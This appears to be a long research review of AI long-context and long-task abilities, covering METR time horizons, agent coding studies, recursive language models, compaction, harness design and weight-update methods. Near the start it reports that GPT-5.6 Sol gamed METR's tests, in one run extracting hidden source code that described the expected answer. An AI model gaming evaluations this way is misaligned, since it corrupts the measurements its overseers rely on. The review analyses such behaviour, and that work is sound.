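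The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29 percent of METR's 228 tasks have no valid measured time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Most of the longer tasks are in this group (METR, 2026). The same METR note puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

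Cheating makes some results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found in June that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one such run, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a new round of METR's measurements, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, states that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

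A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the curve from the data rather than assuming it, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the more recent gains more impressive.

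### How much do the tasks require a model to know?

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions so that a newcomer can attempt them. This design brings them close to passing Byrnes's newcomer test. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

The steps in METR's long tasks typically depend on one another, as in debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Success at the long tasks is evidence that models can use what they learn during tasks that would take a person several hours, but it is little evidence about whether they can build up the kind of knowledge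 an employee gains over months.

That knowledge can matter a lot. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, outside contractors took many times longer than METR's employees to make some real changes to METR's software. The paper also says a one-month horizon would be significant because new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to learn an organisation's context for itself.

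Task length also only partly explains whether a model succeeds. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, its success rates on these tasks would be much more similar.

Some of the difference may come from what METR calls messiness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* scored tasks on 16 properties common in real work, such as novel situations, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

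In METR's tests, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, both for the messier half and for the rest. This is evidence against a fixed barrier for messy work, at least at the modest levels of messiness tested. But messiness isn't the same as load, because a task with few facts can be messy if its goal is vague, and a tidy task can involve hundreds of facts.

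The November update also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Like the failures Greenblatt saw in his smaller research projects, these could come from poor taste rather than poor use of context.

### Work inside a company

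OpenAI has published success rates for agents on its own researchers' tasks, which should require more inside knowledge than METR's tasks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent.

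Even the shorter tasks fall just below the 50 percent mark. The horizon for this work therefore appears to be a few hours at most, compared with the working week reported for Astra on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

Byrnes would expect the large gap but not the rapid improvement. OpenAI's code is mostly private, so unless the company trained its models on that code, familiarity from training cannot easily explain why success on the longer tasks nearly tripled. The increase should be read with caution, because OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

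Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. The serving code probably depends on more systems, but it may also be harder to write for reasons unrelated to context.

### One codebase, many changes

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a fresh copy of a program for each task, so its earlier decisions don't affect later tasks. *SWE-CI* (2026) tests longer maintenance with 100 tasks from real projects. Each task is based on a stretch of project history averaging 233 days and 71 successive changes, and the agent works through dozens of rounds of analysis and coding.

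*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) looked at pairs of changes in which the later one builds on the earlier. Building on an agent's code often made the later change harder, so trouble can start after a single change. The study left out cases in which the agent's earlier change had already solved the later problem, so its sample may not be typical.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed longer sequences of changes and separated two possible causes of added difficulty. When an agent's code still passed all the earlier tests, the study detected no extra difficulty in making the next change. Most of the added difficulty came from test failures that one change left for the next. Agents almost never fixed these failures, so they accumulated.

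Greenblatt's argument relies on models fixing whatever fails their tests. That may work within a single task but not across a sequence of tasks, perhaps because an agent told to make one change has no reason to fix an older problem.

The failures resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. But these mistakes are in the program itself, so a fresh context window would not remove them. An agent also doesn't need to keep track of much to notice a failing test. The remedy may simply be to require the agent to run all the old tests after every change and fix any failures, which would leave only the problems that tests cannot catch.

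### Porting Bun

One of the largest agent projects of 2026, the rewrite of Bun, had unusually good tests. Bun runs JavaScript and manages the packages that JavaScript projects use. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

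The link blog skybrian quotes Sumner's estimate that rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines would take a small team a full year. The port took 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how Sumner split the work among 64 copies of Claude, or about 8,400 lines each. They translated the code in about two days, and every change went through two reviews for faults. Nothing compiled at first, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time.

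Even at five tokens a line, the original program would be about 2.7 million tokens long, so no copy of Claude could have held all of it in a million-token window. None needed to, because Sumner chose a mechanical port with as few changes in behaviour as possible, and the Zig code already settled almost every design question. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. Willison (2026) puts the number of individual checks at a million. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and having Claude adjust the process when something went wrong.

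The result was good enough for real use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version runs on millions of devices.

Under METR's rule for work that many people can share, the port counts as many shorter tasks rather than one year-long task. It does show that agents can produce a huge, working program when the original code and the tests keep the load on each agent small. The compiler errors were a harder test of how agents handle connections between parts, but the compiler identified each error. Redesigning Bun with no old version to copy would be a better test of whether agents can manage a complicated system themselves.

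### Playing Pokémon

Claude had much less help when it played *Pokémon Red*, a game in which the player explores a large world, trains creatures and battles other trainers. The game has no test suite for catching mistakes, which may not become apparent for hours. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three gym leaders. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got stuck in the loops that a commenter on LessWrong described.

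Those loops may partly reflect the design of the harness, which determined what Claude could remember. Even a capable model will return to a dead end if its notes leave it out. Claude also had to read the screen, so some of its wrong turns may have come from misreading the map. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game *Pokémon Blue*. The developer of its harness warned against comparing the two models directly, because they had different tools and received different information.

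Success can be just as hard to interpret, because a harness that saves the right notes and brings them back at the right moment can let a model finish a long game while using only a few facts at a time. To find out how much the model contributes, researchers would have to run several models in the same harness, then run one of those models in several harnesses. *ProgramDistill* does only the first, running all nine models in the same harness. At depth 8, Astra completed twice as many repairs as Opus with the same tools and the same limit on history, so at least some of its advantage must come from the model.

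## Engineering around the model with retrieval, summaries and sub-agents

If a model gets worse as its context fills up, developers can put less into the context. A harness can keep most of a project outside the window and bring in only what the current step needs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published in September 2025, advises developers to aim for the smallest set of useful tokens even when the window has room for more. The methods it describes all leave out something that a later step may need.

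### Retrieval

Suppose the company splits its project file into one small file per service and a folder of amendments. The agent starts with only the file names. When asked for the restart order, it opens the reports file and follows the dependencies from one file to the next. Claude Code works much like this, although it also loads a file of standing instructions at the start. Folder names and dates help it guess which files to open. According to Anthropic, exploring this way is slower than reading text that software selected in advance, and a poorly guided agent can waste its context on dead ends.

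Retrieval works well when each passage names the next one, but it fails when nothing the agent has read points to the passage it needs. If the March amendment calls login "the sign-in service", a search for "login" will miss it, and nothing in the old login entry shows that it is out of date. Search is also a poor way to find services without an owner, because the owner line is missing and there is no text to match.

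### Compaction

An agent's own history also fills the window, and most harnesses deal with this by asking a model to summarise it. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, sets out one procedure in detail. Before each step, the harness counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction if they exceed a set share of the window. The request for a summary has to fit in the window too, so the harness first drops the oldest exchanges until the history is no longer than

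C = W − P − 0.2W

Here W is the window size, P is the length of the instruction to summarise, and 0.2W is space for the summary. With a window of 100,000 tokens and an instruction of 1,000, C is 79,000. If compaction starts at 90,000 tokens, the harness discards at least 11,000 tokens before summarising. The agent then continues with its standing instructions, the user's first message and the summary.

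Harnesses usually wait until the window is 90 to 95 percent full before compacting it, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). But *Slipstream* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting much earlier, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. Compacting early keeps the window clear but requires more summaries, each of which can lose information.

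*KVMem* (2026) argues that some loss is unavoidable. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, if only one history includes the June amendment but both are summarised as "the agent has read the database entry", no model could tell from the summary whether the database now needs login. A summary can be guaranteed to keep what later steps require only if those requirements are known when it is written.

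The agent may not notice the loss either, because a summary with a missing fact can look complete. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes this point and adds that the resulting mistakes appear in the middle of a task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines the loss of side constraints. In the restart example, one such constraint might be an instruction not to touch payroll during office hours, which an agent could break even with a correct restart order.

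Developers can reduce how much information is lost when an agent's context is summarised. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unresolved bugs, and the harness reloads the five files the agent used most recently. The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) organises its summary around goals, constraints, decisions, failed attempts and unfinished work, with references to the original record. It can use these references to recover a lost detail, provided it detects that something is missing.

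A simpler method is to delete old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites earlier work in which this did about as well as summarising. Agents may seldom need old results, or the test tasks may just have seldom required them. The title *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests the second explanation.

### Notes and sub-agents

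An agent can also save facts to a file as it learns them and read the file later. When Claude played Pokémon, it recorded how many steps it had spent training in one place and how many levels its Pikachu had gained, and it mapped the areas it had explored. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued playing.

Notes preserve only what seemed worth writing down at the time, and they can go out of date. If an agent noted in February that login needs the database, the note will look just as reliable in April, after the March amendment has made it wrong. The agent then faces the same interference from old values as if it had read the whole project file.

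A lead agent can divide the work among sub-agents, giving each a narrow task and a fresh context window. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Anthropic says this arrangement did substantially better than a single agent on complex research.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally describes a similar process. Each subproblem opens its own context, the running model sees only that context, and the caller receives only the answer. If a sub-agent finds something odd about login but leaves it out of its answer, the lead agent does not receive that information.

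Connections between the parts are even easier to lose. Suppose two sub-agents each check 200 of the 400 services for clashing settings. Each can check the 19,900 pairs in its own half, but neither can check the other 40,000 of the 79,800 possible pairs, which have one service in each half. To find clashes in those pairs, the lead agent would have to ask for the settings themselves, rather than a report that each half looks fine.

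### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models*, by three researchers at MIT, describes a method that keeps even the user's prompt out of the context window. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in an interactive Python session. It gives the main model the variable's length, its first few characters, and instructions for reading the rest. The model writes code to inspect the text, and the harness runs the code and returns the beginning of the output. The code can also send any part of the text to another model and store the reply in a new variable. The main model can name a variable as its final answer, so the answer can be longer than the model could write in one reply.

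To find out how many services have no owner, the model might first print a few entries to see their format. It could then write a Python loop that sends 20 entries at a time to a second model, asks which lack an owner, and adds up the results. No model has to read all 400 entries at once or keep count. An ordinary agent has to write out each request to a sub-agent, so it can make only a limited number, whereas a loop can make thousands. Qwen3-Coder made so many of these calls that the researchers had to add a warning to its instructions.

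Finding one phrase takes the same amount of work however long the input is, while the work in the OOLONG counting questions grows in proportion to the number of entries. In OOLONG-Pairs, it grows with the square of that number, because the model has to list every pair of users that meets a condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number. With 1,000 entries, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs.

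But a model can classify the 1,000 entries once and use ordinary code to compare the labels, instead of judging all 499,500 pairs. In one example, the recursive system classified entries in batches and then used code to assemble a list of 10,731 pairs. A plain model would have to write out the whole list, which would take roughly 86,000 tokens at eight tokens a pair. Some of the plain model's difficulty with this test may come from the length of the answer.

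The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the average cost per question in brackets where the paper reports it. In the recursive system, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls on parts of the text. The code-running agent had a keyword search tool only for the research questions.

| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
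|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-5 | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Code-running agent | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, calls switched off | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
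| Recursive system, one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive system, two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive system, three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Plain GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the documents were far too long for its input limit of 272,000 tokens, so the score doesn't measure how well it handles complexity. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, went from 0 to 94 percent on those questions when the researchers put the documents in a file instead of the prompt. For very long inputs, most of the gain can come from this change.

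The last two tests are better measures of how systems handle complexity because their inputs fit in the window. On OOLONG, the recursive system scored 20 points higher with one level of calls than with none. It beat plain GPT-5 by 12 points, but that amounts to only about six of the test's 50 questions. Its lead on OOLONG-Pairs is much larger, though that test has only 20 questions.

The file barely helped OpenCode with pairs. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that coding agents tend to write a script that matches text patterns instead of having a model read each entry. According to the paper, recursive language models can read every entry but lack ordinary tools such as file access. It proposes giving each entry an agent with a full set of tools.

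Costs varied widely between runs. A typical recursive run cost less than a typical run of plain GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. With two levels of calls, the average cost on OOLONG was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The compaction baseline cost less than it might have because GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, although using GPT-5 instead made little difference on 20 research questions.

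Extra levels hurt Qwen3-Coder, which is weaker at programming. It scored 48 percent on OOLONG with one level, 26 percent with two and 32 percent with three. It often made syntax errors, and each level gave it more chances to make them. Benefiting from a better harness can therefore still require a better model.

### Does recursion explain the gains?

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) later reran several of these tests in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. GPT-5 scored 53.0 percent on OOLONG with model calls on parts of the text and 50.5 percent without them, an advantage of 2.5 points compared with 20 in the original test. On the code and research questions, GPT-5 did slightly better without the calls. The calls helped Qwen3-Coder on all three tests, but by less than 7 points.

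Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from letting a model work on the text through a program. Their method makes eight attempts, keeps those that reached the most common answer, and favours runs with short reasoning and high stated confidence. It raised GPT-5's OOLONG score to 60.7 percent without recursive calls. The eight attempts require more computation but little extra time, because they run in parallel. The researchers did not rerun OOLONG-Pairs, where recursion had helped GPT-5 most.

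In one set of tests, the recursive system often did worse than the plain model on inputs under 131,000 tokens, whereas *Recursive Language Models* had reported an advantage for GPT-5 at every length above about 16,000 tokens. Recursion also helped less with questions about conversations and ordinary documents than with code and structured data. Conversations are harder to split up because the meaning of one passage may depend on many others.

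Wang (2026) ran a small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with 20 questions per test and one run per condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 percent on OOLONG without recursion, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 percent with one level, but this shows little about its ability to use context, because Wang found that the model without recursion had worked out the answers and lost every point by writing long explanations in the wrong format.

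Recursion also hurt performance on easy questions. Without recursion, DeepSeek found a hidden phrase every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. With two levels of recursion, it took 344.5 seconds and succeeded 70 percent of the time. Once, when asked for "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) supports some of this scepticism. It proves that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve no more than methods such as summarising can, and that the extra power comes from letting the number of levels grow with the problem. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't rule out large practical differences when summaries are poor.

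### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, a test of GPT-6 Astra showed how much a harness can matter even when the model's weights stay the same. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent on one that uses OpenAI's own context management. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

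On the standard harness, Astra must select what to carry forward in visible notes. The second harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 98.6 percent on the second.

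The gain of 36 or 37 points may not all come from better memory, because at least two things changed at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) has the same problem. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching to compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, but OpenAI gave no score for either change alone.

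In ARC Prize's tests, Astra still improved from 35.2 to 96.7 percent with reasoning set to "none". If it really had no hidden reasoning at that setting, preserving such reasoning cannot explain the gain. A test with compaction alone is needed to find the cause.

Familiarity with the harness may matter too. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they were not trained to work the way the standard harness requires. The score also rewards finishing in few actions. A player that forgets a rule and tests it again loses points even if it completes the game, so the difference in scores does not only reflect what the model could solve.

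Other models benefit from other harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. Astra wrote a maze solver, a program to predict the movements of patrols, and another to check its description of the game against what it observed. These programs could keep track of details that the model would otherwise have had to hold in its context.

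Because the rules were new to Astra, these results are better evidence against Byrnes's claim than success at familiar programming tasks would be. But each game is small. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, whereas the claim is about what people learn over weeks and months.

### Who divides the problem?

All these methods depend on choosing what belongs together. In the LessWrong debate with Byrnes, one commenter objected that dividing a problem well is difficult and that developers cannot treat it as an afterthought. To split the project file safely, an agent has to know which services affect one another, and finding that out may be most of the work.

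*Recursive Language Models* contains some evidence for this objection, from a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent of them by itself and 50.6 percent as a recursive system, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent and its computer science score from 40.4 to 11.0. The researchers then told it to list the subproblems and their dependencies first, copy each question word for word, and check each answer before using it in the next step. Its mathematics score rose to 32.0 percent, its computer science score to 46.0 and its overall score to 65.6.

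Similar advice lowered the plain model's overall score to 28.6 percent, so the model needed the tools as well as the plan. On logic and chess problems, the recursive system improved greatly even without the advice, perhaps because it could write programs to search for the answers. For mathematics and computer science, the human-written advice supplied a plan that the model had not worked out itself.

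Another commenter replied that large organisations divide work all the time, imperfectly but well enough to keep modern economies running, and that their successes go unreported. A third commenter thought organisations succeed partly because employees can ignore a bad division of labour and do what is useful. A sub-agent that can only answer the question it received cannot do this. A harness could let it question its instructions or contact other sub-agents, but every exchange would add to some agent's context.

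Modular software is a stronger example for the optimists. A programmer can change how the login code stores passwords without reading the billing code, as long as the login code still responds to billing requests in the same way. Well-designed boundaries between modules reduce how much a person or model has to know at once. The port of Bun benefited from this because the old program already had a structure that 64 copies of Claude could follow.

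Someone still had to design that structure. The project file is modular too, but its amendments change how the services depend on one another, so an agent could understand every entry and still restart the services in the wrong order. When a company is designing something new, it may not know where to put the boundaries until its first attempt has failed.

### What the tools take over

These tools remove some of the difficulty. Code can count 400 owners or compare 499,500 pairs of labels without skipping any, and text left in a file does not distract a model that never reads it. The tools should help most with questions like the owner count, where every entry needs the same treatment and the results are easy to combine.

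The restart order is different, because the agent has to discover which passages matter. With retrieval, the difficulty is choosing what to search for. With compaction, the summariser has to predict what later steps will need, and with sub-agents, the lead agent has to notice which of their findings affect one another. Lee compares attention to a database without an index, where software must scan every record to find one. An index makes the search much faster, but only for the kinds of question its designer anticipated.

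*Realize What Matters* (2026) points out that neither coding agents nor recursive language models build an intermediate representation of the documents they search. If the engineer asks about the restart order on Monday and about a login failure on Tuesday, the agent has to trace many of the same connections twice unless it saved them in notes. An employee who worked out the order on Monday would already understand much of what she needed on Tuesday.

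## Changing the model through training, attention design and weight updates

Developers who can change the model itself, and not just its harness, can train it on longer inputs, redesign its attention so that long inputs take less compute, or let it store what it reads in its weights. Only the last directly addresses Byrnes's objection that a model reading a project file stays a newcomer to the project.

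### Training on longer inputs

An and colleagues traced part of the problem to how rarely training connects distant tokens, so one remedy is to train more on such connections. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) describes doing this with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question about a document several times, and training strengthens the reasoning behind answers that score better than the rest of the group. The documents start short and get longer in stages, which keeps training stable. Grading the answers is also difficult. A strict text match rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, while a looser check accepts some wrong ones, so the method combines different kinds of check.

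*QwenLong-L1* reports substantial gains on seven benchmarks, all of which consist of questions about documents. These results don't show whether the training would also help a model count owners or trace a variable.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open models, V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek trained both on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million, with extra long documents such as scientific papers in the training data. Before any reinforcement learning, Flash scored 44.7 percent on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts. Its predecessor, V3.2, scored 40.2 percent with more than twice as many parameters, so extra parameters can't explain the gain. DeepSeek changed the data, the attention design and other parts of the model at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

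Pro scored 51.5 percent on the same test. DeepSeek trained Flash and Pro on nearly the same amount of text with largely the same settings, so they come closer than most commercial models to differing only in size. Reasoning changes how their scores compare at a million tokens.

| Model | Reasoning | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | None | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| V4-Flash | High | 76.9 | 59.3 |
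| V4-Flash | Max | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| V4-Pro | None | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Pro | High | 83.3 | 56.5 |
| V4-Pro | Max | 83.5 | 62.0 |

On CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use than MRCR, Pro leads by 20 points without reasoning but by only 1.5 points at the highest reasoning setting. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that on much shorter inputs, writing out steps removed most of the difference between models of different sizes.

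The models were trained at a million tokens, but their MRCR scores were stable only up to 128,000 tokens and visibly lower beyond that.

### Attention that reads less

A standard transformer stores an entry for every earlier token and reads all of these entries each time it generates a new token. DeepSeek-V4 shrinks this store using two methods that alternate from layer to layer.

In one kind of layer, the model blends every four tokens into one entry. A fast scoring step then picks the entries that look most relevant, and attention reads only those. Flash picks 512 and Pro picks 1,024. A million tokens make 250,000 entries, so Pro reads about 0.4 percent of them. The other kind of layer blends every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 at a million tokens. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens unblended. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026)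 counts 21 layers of the first kind in Flash and 20 of the second.

At a million tokens, Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and 10 percent of the memory for stored entries. For Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 percent. The savings over a standard transformer are larger, because V3.2 already used a form of selective attention. But the scoring step still has to scan all the four-token entries, so the computation for each new token keeps growing with the length of the text, though from a much lower base.

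None of this shows that the design makes a model better at linking facts. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) observes that such designs reduce the computing resources needed for each token but not the number of tokens that reach the model. On DeepSeek's own tests, Pro at its highest setting beat Gemini 3.1 Pro but trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about 9 points on MRCR and 10 on CorpusQA. Other differences between the models also affect those scores.

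Selection might reduce dilution. By the formula for attention weights, a token with a 10-point lead gets a weight of about 0.02 among a million tokens. If the scoring step picks that token, it would get about 0.97 among the 640 entries that a selecting layer in Flash reads. The scoring step is likely to pick lookalikes such as billing-test too, so selection should help more against length than against interference.

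Selection could make some questions about the project file harder to answer. The seven passages behind the restart order come to about 700 tokens, which would fit easily into Flash's 512 entries if the scoring step selected them. The 400 owner lines come to about 6,000 tokens, three times what those entries cover. The heavily blended layers cover the whole file, but each of their entries mixes nearly a whole service's worth of text. To count owners exactly, Flash would probably have to work through the list in writing, making a new selection at each token.

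Cheaper tokens could still improve accuracy indirectly, because users can afford more reasoning over a long input. Reasoning raised Flash's CorpusQA score by about 45 points.

### Storing a text in the weights

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, treat reading as a short spell of training. In their main tests, attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, and the model has to store anything older in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, the software compares the model's predictions with the actual text and makes an adjustment:

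new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the average prediction error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 adjustments. They change only certain layers in the last quarter of the model, each paired with a fixed layer that preserves earlier knowledge.

Ordinary training does not prepare a model for these weight adjustments. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure during training, measured the prediction error after the adjustments, and chose starting weights that made that error low. In a small demonstration with a model that had no attention, the adjustments barely helped from ordinary starting weights, but with the prepared weights the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

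At 3 billion parameters, the method predicted text slightly better than full attention and kept that advantage up to 128,000 tokens, where it ran 2.7 times as fast. But prediction error is averaged over all the words in a text, so a model can reduce it by getting better at predicting subject and style without retaining a single exact number. Tandon and colleagues deliberately accept this loss of detail, and compare the model to a student who remembers the ideas of a first lecture but not its first word. The loss is harder to accept when an engineer needs a specific detail, such as the March amendment.

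Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, store a document in an adapter, a small add-on to weights that otherwise stay fixed. A LoRA adapter changes a table of weights W to

W′ = W + αBA

where α is a scaling factor and A and B are two thin tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. A and B at rank 8 (their narrow side) hold only 64,000 between them.

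Developers normally need a separate training run to make an adapter. Charakorn and colleagues trained a network that generates one directly from a document in less than a second. During that training, one copy of the language model answered questions with the document in its context, and another answered with only the adapter. The network learned to generate adapters that made the two copies give similar answers.

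The adapter let Gemma 2 2B, which has an 8,000-token window, recall a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5 percent of the score that the same model got with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also tested the adapter on DROP, which requires reasoning such as counting or arithmetic over a passage, and ROPES, which requires applying background knowledge to a new situation. It beat the other methods of storing a passage in weights on both, but the passages are short, so these results are weak evidence about how it would handle hundreds of linked facts.

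The method may handle linked facts in long documents poorly, because it cuts the text into chunks, makes an adapter for each chunk separately and then joins the adapters. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the project file would be split into 13. If the old login entry and the March amendment fell into different chunks, the combined adapter could hold both versions of the login requirements, and no step would have compared them.

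*Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about twenty times larger than earlier targets. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's top guess for the next token was right 84.9 percent of the time when it was given the correct preceding text, roughly 22 points better than without the adapter. This is still far from exact recall, since if errors were independent, the model would get a whole 20-token line right only about 4 percent of the time. *Internalizer* presents the network as a starting point and leaves its effect on real tasks to later work.

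### The textbook of a new science

Byrnes thinks a model could not understand, criticise or extend a science wholly unlike anything in its training data, even with a textbook on it in the context window. He distinguishes information, such as which service depends on which, from knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking that later learning can build on. In his view, longer windows and better notes supply only information, so excellent notes could not give a teenager the expertise they could gain from 20 years of work, and no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

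Byrnes doubts that a transformer with fixed weights can reproduce an entirely different learning algorithm. Suppose a program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds, and a transformer trains on a record of that learning. Once the transformer's own weights stop changing, it would have to reproduce the effects of all the program's weight changes using only what it computes while reading its context. Letting the transformer write out its reasoning doesn't change his mind, though he accepts that a model can imitate a small number of learning steps.

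The imitation argument seems stronger than the textbook example. The Breakout program has to discover everything itself, while a textbook already contains the finished concepts. GPT-2 would fail with any textbook because it could barely reason about familiar subjects, but a current model already has extensive knowledge of mathematics and science. It is uncertain how much of that knowledge would help with an alien subject, and Byrnes offers his answer as an opinion.

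One commenter on LessWrong suggested that a model learning from its context may approximate Bayesian learning, which weighs hypotheses by the evidence, until it runs out of capacity. The commenter proposed that the model could then turn what it had learned into training data, update its weights and continue. Byrnes replied that the right hypothesis for a new science would be far outside the range the model could consider, however long the context. He left open whether a system that kept updating its weights might work.

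According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, models can often learn a new task from context, but there is no general recipe for carrying that learning beyond the context. It describes models as weakest at cumulative learning, where learning one subject makes the next easier, as it does for a mathematician. It gives a more hopeful view of an older problem, that training on new material erases old knowledge, because studies have found less of this in larger models. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, so it is not clear that scale helps.

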